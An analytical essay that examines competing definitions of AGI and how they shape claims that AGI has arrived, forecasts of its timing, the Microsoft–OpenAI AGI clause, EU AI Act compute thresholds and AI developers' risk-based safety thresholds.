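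Walsh could be right even if Astra did very well on every benchmark. Suppose it fails one everyday task in a thousand. A random sample of 100 tasks then has about a 90% chance of containing no failures (0.999¹⁰⁰), while critics who look for failures can try thousands of tasks and publish the few that Astra gets wrong. Such examples would refute a claim that Astra can do everything a person can, but they would be much weaker evidence against a claim that it can do most tasks, because they don't show how common the failures are.

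### Have critics moved the goalposts?

Demski says that people who deny current models are human-level are moving the goalposts. This is a common complaint, and the tendency to stop treating an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it is called the AI effect. For example, playing chess well seemed to require deep thought until Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, after which many people regarded chess as mere calculation.

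But people sometimes abandon a test because it never measured what they wanted it to. Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s, hid its weak grasp of language by asking questions such as "Why do you think that is?", and some users believed it understood them. Kahn adds that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman officially passed a Turing test competition in 2014, although it lacked most human cognitive skills. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who believe AGI has arrived, also warn that people tend to mistake fluent language for intelligence.

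If a driver passes an eye test by memorising the letters on the chart, an optician who brings out a new chart is applying the same standard, which is whether the driver can see. The standard changes if the driver reads every new chart and the optician then demands eyesight better than almost anyone's. ARC Prize did something like bringing out a new chart when it replaced its puzzles with games, since it had reason to think that developers had trained models on similar puzzles.

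The dispute over Marcus's standard is harder to judge. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his reply that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also cited ten varied tasks that he and the researcher Miles Brundage had proposed, where success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and adds that Marcus helped develop *A Definition of AGI*, whose baseline is a well-educated adult.

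Marcus can fairly reply that he and Brundage published their conditions, so anyone can check whether a system meets them. A system that passed eight tasks that are beyond nearly every individual would have a strong claim to be AGI. But failing them wouldn't show that a system falls short of a well-educated adult, who would probably fail them too.

People who say human-level AI has arrived can also change the definition of AGI, making it easier to meet without any improvement in the technology. Many later definitions, for example, left out physical work as robots continued to struggle with it. Fridman's definition replaced the whole range of human abilities with a single business success, and Huang interpreted it as allowing that success to be temporary.

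### Facts and words

Some of these disagreements would disappear if everyone adopted the same definition. Others would continue because people disagree about what AI systems can do.

| Disagreement | Facts or the meaning of AGI? | Would an agreed definition end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is mediocre ability at almost everything enough? | Meaning | Yes |
| Must an AGI have a body, be conscious or think as people do? | Meaning | Yes, if the definition included or excluded each of these |
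| Can an eight-year-old do simple things that Astra can't? | Facts | No |
| Does Astra outperform people at most economically valuable work? | Both | No; someone would still have to test it |
| Can written notes replace continual learning? | Both | It could settle whether notes are allowed, but not how well they work |

The last disagreement came up in Brockman's interview with Stratechery, when the interviewer suggested that an AGI might need to learn continually and that writing things down might be only a step towards that. Brockman replied that how a system remembers is a detail as long as it can learn from its users and adapt to them, and that simple notes had worked far better than anyone would have expected two years earlier. They could test whether a system with notes learns a new job as well as a person does over several months, but the result could settle the argument only if neither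 insisted that learning must change the model itself.

Definitions also reflect what people care about. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing AI with an isolated individual leaves out something essential. That omission matters to parents choosing someone to look after their child, though a client who wants a tax return can reasonably ignore it. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raises a similar objection to the definition in OpenAI's charter. She told Information Age that what counts as "economically valuable" depends on wages, laws and what societies choose to reward, and that the phrase favours productivity over care and ethical judgement.

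Suppose Brockman and Walsh agreed that an AGI must match the median skilled adult on at least 90% of a published list of 1,000 computer tasks. If Walsh found 20 simple tasks on the list that Astra fails, Astra could still qualify by passing 950 of the others. If they had instead agreed that an AGI must pass every task, any one of Walsh's examples would disqualify it. Either definition would end their argument about what "AGI" means, but they would still have to run the tests and agree on which harness Astra could use.

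On the evidence available in September 2026, Astra was an AGI by Demski's definition, as GPT-4 had been, but not by any definition that requires physical work. For definitions between these two, nobody had published enough evidence to decide. Astra had no published AGI Score, and DeepMind's framework still lacked many of the tests it needed. GPT-5.5 had matched or beaten professionals on most of one benchmark of paid work and failed nearly all of another.

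Rebecca Johnson rejects the claim that Astra is AGI because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to call the claim unproven, but it applies equally to a confident denial. Someone who says Astra is definitely not AGI also needs to specify which tasks it would have to do to qualify, and how well.

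## How much do forecasts depend on the definition?

A forecast of AGI needs a definition as much as a claim that AGI has arrived does. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), asks how anyone will check it a year later. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and he checks all of a prediction's conditions instead of just the easiest. By that standard, two of the previous year's ten came true, five partly came true and three failed. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check. By Demski's definition, AGI already existed when Benaich made the prediction, but by Gubrud's it won't exist until there are capable robots.

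Forecasters who define their target have given median dates from 2027 to 2116. A median date is the one by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Some of that 89-year range comes from differences between the targets, but some comes from who answered, when they answered and how the question was worded.

### Two questions on one forecasting site

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the easier of its two main AGI questions in January 2020. The resolution criteria, which are the written conditions that decide when a question has come true, require a single system to do four things:

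- pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" (what is too big?)
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
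- explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

The harder question asks about the "first general AI system", which must do these four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose the machine
- control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions
- average at least 90% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject
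- solve at least 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt

Leading models have almost certainly met the two exam conditions in the easier question. A model that can solve 97.6% of FrontierMath's hardest problems should have no trouble with school mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that it could also learn Montezuma's Revenge, but somebody would have to demonstrate this within the time limit.

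The Turing test is harder to judge. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. Exam questions are fixed, whereas a judge can keep changing the subject until the machine makes a mistake. In *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, an AI-generated news article, Smith (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, credits models such as GPT-4.5 with three of the milestones, including an equivalent of the Turing test. The two sides may disagree because they have different judges in mind. It is much easier to fool a stranger for five minutes than an expert who has studied earlier chatbots.

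AI companies also have little reason to enter such a test. They usually train their assistants to say that they are AI, and an assistant that writes a good sonnet in four seconds would be too capable to pass as human. The question could therefore stay open for years after a company becomes able to build a system that meets the conditions.

The model car is the clearest obstacle in the harder question, because robots still fail at most household tasks. Someone who expects AI to do all office work by 2028 could reasonably give a much later date for this question. The rules also accept a credible statement from a developer that its system meets all four conditions. Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" wouldn't qualify, because he left it to his readers to decide whether Astra was AGI.

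In July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI. By late October, they had moved to 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, according to Metaculus. About 1,800 people had answered the question about weakly general AI, and about 1,900 had answered the one about general AI.

The forecast date for weakly general AI first moved earlier and then later, even as the technology improved. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year before and 2050 in early 2020. The question was still open after January 2026 had passed. Forecasters may have chosen later dates because they realised how strictly Metaculus would apply the conditions, or because they began to doubt that anyone would run the tests. They can't have thought AI had got worse, since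 it improved enormously in the meantime.

The site's forecasts are also hard to reconcile with one another. In a third question, the median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence is 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians from different groups don't have to add up, and only 357 people answered the third question. But the order could also be right, because developers might build a superintelligence before anyone tries to have a robot assemble a model car.

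In their review of AGI forecasting for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues say that forecasting sites and prediction markets in general need conditions that somebody can verify, which makes the target narrower and usually easier to reach than the broad idea of AGI. The researchers therefore expect these sources to give earlier dates than surveys do.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

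A survey can ask about milestones that no referee could verify. In 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies expectations about AI, and her colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers about two such milestones. Sarma and colleagues report median dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

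The two milestones are almost the same. If machines outperform people at every task a surgeon does, they can presumably do the surgeon's job, so full automation should not take another 69 years. Sarma and colleagues describe the second milestone as also requiring economic deployment, which could justify a delay, but survey respondents were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether it would be adopted.

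A better explanation is a framing effect, in which the way a question is asked changes people's answers. Before answering the labour version, researchers gave dates for particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thought about which occupation would be automated last. Someone who has just imagined a robot surgeon will probably be more cautious than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. Different researchers answered the two versions, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers.

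The way a question is framed can also change the forecast, even when the milestone stays the same. A survey can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, such choices can move the median forecast by ten to fifteen years.

The direction of change is more reliable than the dates. A year earlier, the same survey had produced medians of 2060 and 2164, so the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second moved 48. Sarma and colleagues found that AGI forecasts also moved earlier across surveys, forecasting sites and models that extrapolate from computing power, although the dates from these methods differ by decades.

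In a specialist review, Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence inconsistently, in one place as outperforming people at every task and in another as doing most professions at least as well as a typical person. The second definition sets a much lower standard, and a reader could easily apply the 2047 forecast to it by mistake.

### A panel with a demanding definition

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. For the April and May 2026 survey, it defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This resembles DeepMind's Expert AGI level under a nine-in-ten rule, with a cost limit added. Lee gives the experts' median date as 2050. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2047 for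 the superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions.

Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Someone who held that view, and who also put the conditional chance of AGI by 2050 at 50%, would see only a 40% overall chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance would reach 50% sometime after 2050, when the conditional chance reached 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Quoting "AGI by 2050" without the condition therefore overstates the experts' confidence.

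Experts may also choose a comfortable distance instead of estimating a date. Sarma and colleagues cite research, based on limited data, which found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 was 24 years ahead, and so was the panel's date of 2050 in 2026. However, the 2022 survey's date of 2060 was 38 years ahead, so the pattern doesn't explain every result.

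### An AGI Score of 95%

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) forecast when a company will release a model with an AGI Score above 95%. Khoja, who helped create the score, gives a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

The 95% threshold requires at least half marks in every domain, because each of the ten domains is worth ten points and a model can lose no more than five overall. High scores elsewhere therefore can't make up for a serious weakness, as they normally can in an average. A successor to GPT-5 that still scored zero for long-term memory storage would miss the threshold even if it were perfect at everything else, so Khoja's forecast depends largely on progress in memory.

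Khoja and Hiscott consider what kind of advance each missing ability would take. They expect ordinary engineering to supply most of these abilities. On one spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with a human average of 88.9%. They think long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models, and they call it the most uncertain part of the forecast. A reader who doubts that this breakthrough will come by 2028 can change that judgement and keep the rest of the analysis.

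They compare their forecast with that of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. They acknowledge that he may mean something different by "AGI", in which case he and Khoja might agree completely about when models will acquire long-term memory.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has used several thresholds. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Writing code is only part of a programmer's job, which also includes deciding what the program should do. His best-known threshold, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", is much higher. Khoja and Hiscott recall that in 2024 he predicted it might be reached as early as 2026. "As early as" doesn't give a median date, since someone who saw a 10% chance by 2026 and an even chance by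 2032 could have said the same thing.

### From AGI to the automated coder

The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones in the automation of AI research. The milestones in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) run from the automated coder to superintelligence.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, say a company has reached the automated coder milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Suppose the engineers could produce 100 units of software a month without AI, the AI could produce 120 without the engineers, and together they produce 400. The company would choose to keep the AI, so it has an automated coder, but laying off the engineers would reduce its output by 70%. A company can therefore reach the milestone while its engineers are still very useful.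 The milestone is also hard to observe, because no company is likely to face that choice.

In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. One reason was new evidence that the time horizons METR measures were doubling faster than he had thought. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that threefold reduction brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 × 4 ≈ 6.3). On that rough calculation, the lower requirement accounts for about a third of the change.

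By August, the group considered time horizons a weak basis for the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and extrapolate from how fast the remainder doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5, and three doublings would raise it to 4, which means a fivefold speed-up.

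In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI.

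Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had previously given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. This time the change came mainly from new evidence. The group published quickly and warned that its calculations might contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi responded to the same evidence but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

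### Which gaps come from the definition?

The table brings the forecasts together. Several of the entries in the last column aren't ordinary medians.

| Definition or milestone | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI", undefined | Benaich, as reported by Lee | October 2026 | 2027 (no median) |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users | October 2026 | September 2027 |
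| First general AI, including robotics | Metaculus users | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Machines better than people at every task | AI researchers, in the AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, in the AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 2116 |
| Better than the 90th percentile on 90% of non-physical work, with a cost limit | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
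| The same | Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AGI Score above 95% | Khoja, in Khoja and Hiscott | October 2025 | End of 2028 |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Probably during 2027, without a slowdown |
| "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Amodei | 2024 | As early as 2026 (no median) |

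The most informative comparisons change only one thing. Metaculus users answered both of the site's questions under the same system, so most of the gap of three years and two months between the medians probably comes from the questions' different conditions. Everyone in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey used the same definition, so the three-year gap between the experts and the superforecasters comes from differences between the respondents. The 69-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates comes mostly from wording, because the milestones hardly differ.

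The gap between November 2030 and 2050 is much harder to explain, because Metaculus users and the institute's experts are different groups who answered at different times and used different definitions. The users' definition includes assembling a model car, while the experts' definition leaves out physical work, so in that respect the users gave an earlier date for a harder target. However, the experts' standard for cognitive work is higher, and we can't tell from the published medians how much this matters. The condition about 2100 doesn't explain the gap, since removing it would make the experts' date even later. To separate the causes, a researcher could randomly assign half of each group to each definition and survey everyone in the same week.

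Differences between respondents probably explain much of the variation in forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, and this view may have affected which forecasts he chose to include, though he also criticises his own for being too slow.

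People also disagree when the target is clear. An earlier survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues. An agreed definition of AGI could not remove this kind of disagreement. Evidence may resolve this one, because OpenAI claims to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the seven.

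Some disagreements about dates disappear once people specify which stage they mean. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first system with an ability, its widespread use and its measurable effects on society. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to rise. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but using a chatbot takes much less effort than rebuilding a factory.

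### Forecasting specific functions

One response to these problems is to forecast particular functions instead of AGI. A programmer choosing a career would find it more useful to know when an automated coder will arrive than when a machine will arrive that can also assemble model cars. Narrow questions also tend to be resolved sooner. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasters have no resolved forecasts by which to judge their accuracy, and recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones to help build a track record.

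AI companies now report milestones of this kind. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an "automated research intern", defined as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The same month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

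These targets are more specific than AGI, but each company defined its own milestone and judged its own progress. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the OpenAI agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, so "intern" fairly describes the supervision involved. Anthropic used its own models for its index ratings. A different rater might disagree about who led a project in which a person chose the question and Claude did almost everything else.

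METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is a partial outside check, but it measures speed, not the share of work that AI leads. If Claude did the 26% of work it leads in no time and the rest took as long as before, output would rise by about 35% (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The 26% and the 1.7 could both be right, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. A forecast of the index is therefore not a forecast of the speed of research.

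The same problem arises on a larger scale when a narrow question replaces a broad one. Metaculus could declare that weakly general AI exists because a chatbot fooled some judges and explored 24 rooms in a video game. Those results would be very little evidence that it could look after a client's accounts for a year. An automated coder would matter much more, but it could still be bad at teaching or nursing. Developers can also aim directly at a narrow target once they know forecasters are watching it.

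The AI Futures Project cares about coding because it expects automated research to improve AI at everything else. That expectation is itself a forecast, and people can disagree about it even if they give the same answer to a survey question about automated coders. Suppose two people both see a 60% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2028. If it arrives, one expects a 50% chance that AI will match professionals at most office work within two years, while the other expects a 10% chance. The first person therefore sees a 30% chance of broadly capable AI by this route by the end of 2030, and the second sees only 6%.

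## What happens when contracts, laws and safety policies need a threshold?

Forecasters can mean different things by AGI without much harm, but in a contract or law the term has to mean the same thing to everyone bound by it. Microsoft and OpenAI learned how hard this is after making billions of dollars depend on when AGI arrived.

### The Microsoft-OpenAI clause

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which doesn't explain how to count "most economically valuable work".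 According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI, and had a financial reason to do so.

The two companies also had a private definition. In December 2024, The Information reported that under their 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the charter's standard. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the condition seemed to postpone AGI, for contractual purposes, by many years.

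An earnings total is a poor definition of general intelligence. A company that earned $10 billion a year from a chatbot it never improved would reach the total in ten years. A laboratory that built a system more capable than any person and gave it away would never reach it.

The $100 billion profit threshold makes more sense as a commercial term, because it would have protected investors' returns before their rights expired. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court, set a target of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion. That target is close to $100 billion, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Microsoft wanted AGI to "arrive" only after it had made its money. The wording still left room for a dispute, because the "ability" to make $100 billion has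 to be forecast, while accountants can add up profits already made.

By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were in acrimonious negotiations, partly because they could not agree on what AGI meant, according to Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. Some OpenAI executives believed they were close to declaring AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed such self-declared milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

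A new agreement in October 2025 took the final decision away from OpenAI by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. It also made fewer of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and an amendment in April 2026 apparently ended that dependence for the remaining rights. The table compares the terms that Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026) announced.

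| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
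| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, until AGI | Through any company's cloud service |

The panel kept one company from judging its own case, but it did not settle what counts as AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* points out that the companies had published no clear definition, criteria or names of panel members. They may have settled some of this in private. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

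Two months later, the companies announced that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both concluded from those words that the AGI clause no longer applies. They are very probably right, since the announcement doesn't mention AGI and replaces the conditions with dates and a cap, but the contract itself is not public. The exclusivity that AGI would have ended was already under strain. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI had made deals with the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google before the amendment.

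Less than five months later, Greg Brockman was talking of "the AGI era". Under the October terms, a formal declaration that AGI had been reached would have gone to the panel, and the payments would have depended on its decision.

### What makes a contractual threshold workable

Builders and their customers face a similar problem when the final payment for a house is due on "completion". The builder wants to call the house finished as early as possible, and the customer may want to find one more fault. They can usually settle the question because a surveyor can compare the house with drawings that both sides approved before work began. The October agreement provided for an assessor but, as far as anyone outside the companies could tell, no agreed standard for the assessor to apply.

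A definition of AGI precise enough for a contract would need everything that the short definitions leave out: a list of tasks, a human baseline, a success rate, a rule for combining the results, and limits on cost and tools. OpenAI and Microsoft would have to agree on these before they knew which choices would favour them. They would also need a deadline for the panel's decision, because one company could profit from delay. If OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion a year until the panel decided, each month of deliberation would be worth about $830 million to Microsoft.

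Sudden consequences make disputes worse. If the same payments fell by a tenth for every ten points a system gained on an agreed test, an argument over two points would be worth $200 million a year instead of $10 billion. Companies can also limit the damage with a fallback date, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in October for the rights to research methods. Those rights would have expired after 2030 even if the panel had never met.

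The April terms go further and use only dates and amounts of money. Like the old $100 billion figure, the cap on payments limits how much Microsoft can collect, but it isn't treated as a measure of intelligence. The drawback is that the terms no longer depend on what the technology can do. Microsoft will keep its rights through 2032 even if OpenAI builds something far more capable than either company expected.

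### How EU law regulates generality

Legislators can't use a date as their threshold, because a date doesn't indicate how dangerous a system will be. The European Union's AI Act avoids the term AGI and regulates "general-purpose AI models". Such a model must display "significant generality", be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be capable of being built into a variety of other products.

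The word "competently" in the Act has no human baseline, unlike the Competent level of Morris and colleagues. The Act's recitals (introductory notes) suggest that a model has significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and was trained on a large amount of data. A chatbot from 2023 and a quasi-AGI both easily meet that threshold.

The European Commission made the test more practical in its July 2025 guidelines, which treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (calculations such as an addition or a multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The figure is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training took ten times as much computation, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

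Developers can estimate the total with a rule of thumb. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or part of one:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with a billion parameters would reach 10²³ after about 17 trillion tokens. With the same data, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵, where the stricter tier begins.

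The stricter tier is for models with "systemic risk". A model belongs there if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the comparison is with other models, not with people. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model trained with fewer operations in the tier, after considering evidence such as benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of business users.

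All developers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers in the stricter tier also have to test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

None of this requires anything close to AGI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which is enough for the stricter tier, although GPT-4's AGI Score is only 27%. Setting the threshold below AGI seems sensible for a safety law, because the rules would be useful for years before experts agreed that a model was AGI.

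### What computation misses

Before a training run begins, its developer knows roughly how much computation it will need. The chips and electricity are so expensive that a company would struggle to hide a very large run. Capability tests have neither advantage, because there is nothing to test until a model exists.

Computation is only an indirect measure of ability, however, and the relation between them changes as methods improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ in two years and 5 × 10²⁴ in three, so the equally capable later model would fall below the threshold. The threshold would still cover new models far better than GPT-4, along with inefficiently trained ones that were no better. The Commission can adjust the figure, but only after it notices that the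 figure is out of date.

Total training computation also leaves out most of what happens after training. For example, a different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but a law based on training computation would treat the model the same with any harness. The harness may come from a customer who has never trained a model.

Computation thresholds can also miss a small model trained to imitate a large one. The Act's recitals partly address this by counting the computation used to produce artificial training data, but an outside developer can train on a large model's published answers without having trained the large model itself. Computation thresholds also don't account for subject matter. A small model trained on genetic sequences could pose a greater biological danger than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

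### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI developers' own safety policies base their thresholds on the dangers a model could pose. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version adopted in April 2025, has two thresholds in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

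| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
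| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 speed |

These definitions still contain vague words, such as "meaningful" and "many", but they are much easier to test than AGI, because testers can build a realistic network and see whether the model breaks into it. They also connect each ability with suitable precautions, which a company couldn't choose if it knew only that its model was AGI. For example, a company that learns its model is dangerous in cybersecurity can restrict that use, monitor for attacks and guard the model against theft.

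OpenAI was able to apply a safety threshold to GPT-6 Astra while people still disagreed about whether the model was AGI. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it said Astra was its first model to do so. It limited access to the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

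The August announcement also raises the question of the burden of proof. Weak tests will make every model look safe if a developer applies precautions only after proving that a model is dangerous, but they lead to more caution if it applies precautions whenever it cannot rule the danger out. OpenAI took the second approach in August, and in February with an earlier coding model that it treated as High.

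Lists of specific dangers have two weaknesses. First, people can't set a threshold for a danger they haven't thought of, and a general system is more likely than a narrow one to produce surprises. Second, lists can miss effects that come from breadth itself. AI that could do most office work fairly well might leave millions of people unemployed without reaching the Critical level for any listed danger. A government planning unemployment benefits would learn more from a measure of generality than from a test of hacking ability.

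The other weakness is that the developer usually writes the thresholds, runs the tests and chooses the response. It can revise the policy at any time, including just before a model would have crossed a threshold. Companies can also set different thresholds for the same danger, so one might restrict a model that another would treat as ordinary.

### Aguirre's three-part test

Aguirre wants governments to set the thresholds and base them on general properties as well as particular risks. *Keep the Future Human* proposes rules that become stricter as a system combines more of the three properties he takes the letters AGI to stand for: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

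| Strong in how many of the three? | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | No requirements | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A stricter safety case, covering control, shutdown and resistance to misuse |

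A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that the risk of major harm is below a permitted level. The developer has to make it, so uncertainty counts against release. Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties pay for any harm those systems cause, even if nobody had been careless. Lighter rules for the other categories would give companies a financial reason to build systems that are expert but narrow, or general but dependent on a person.

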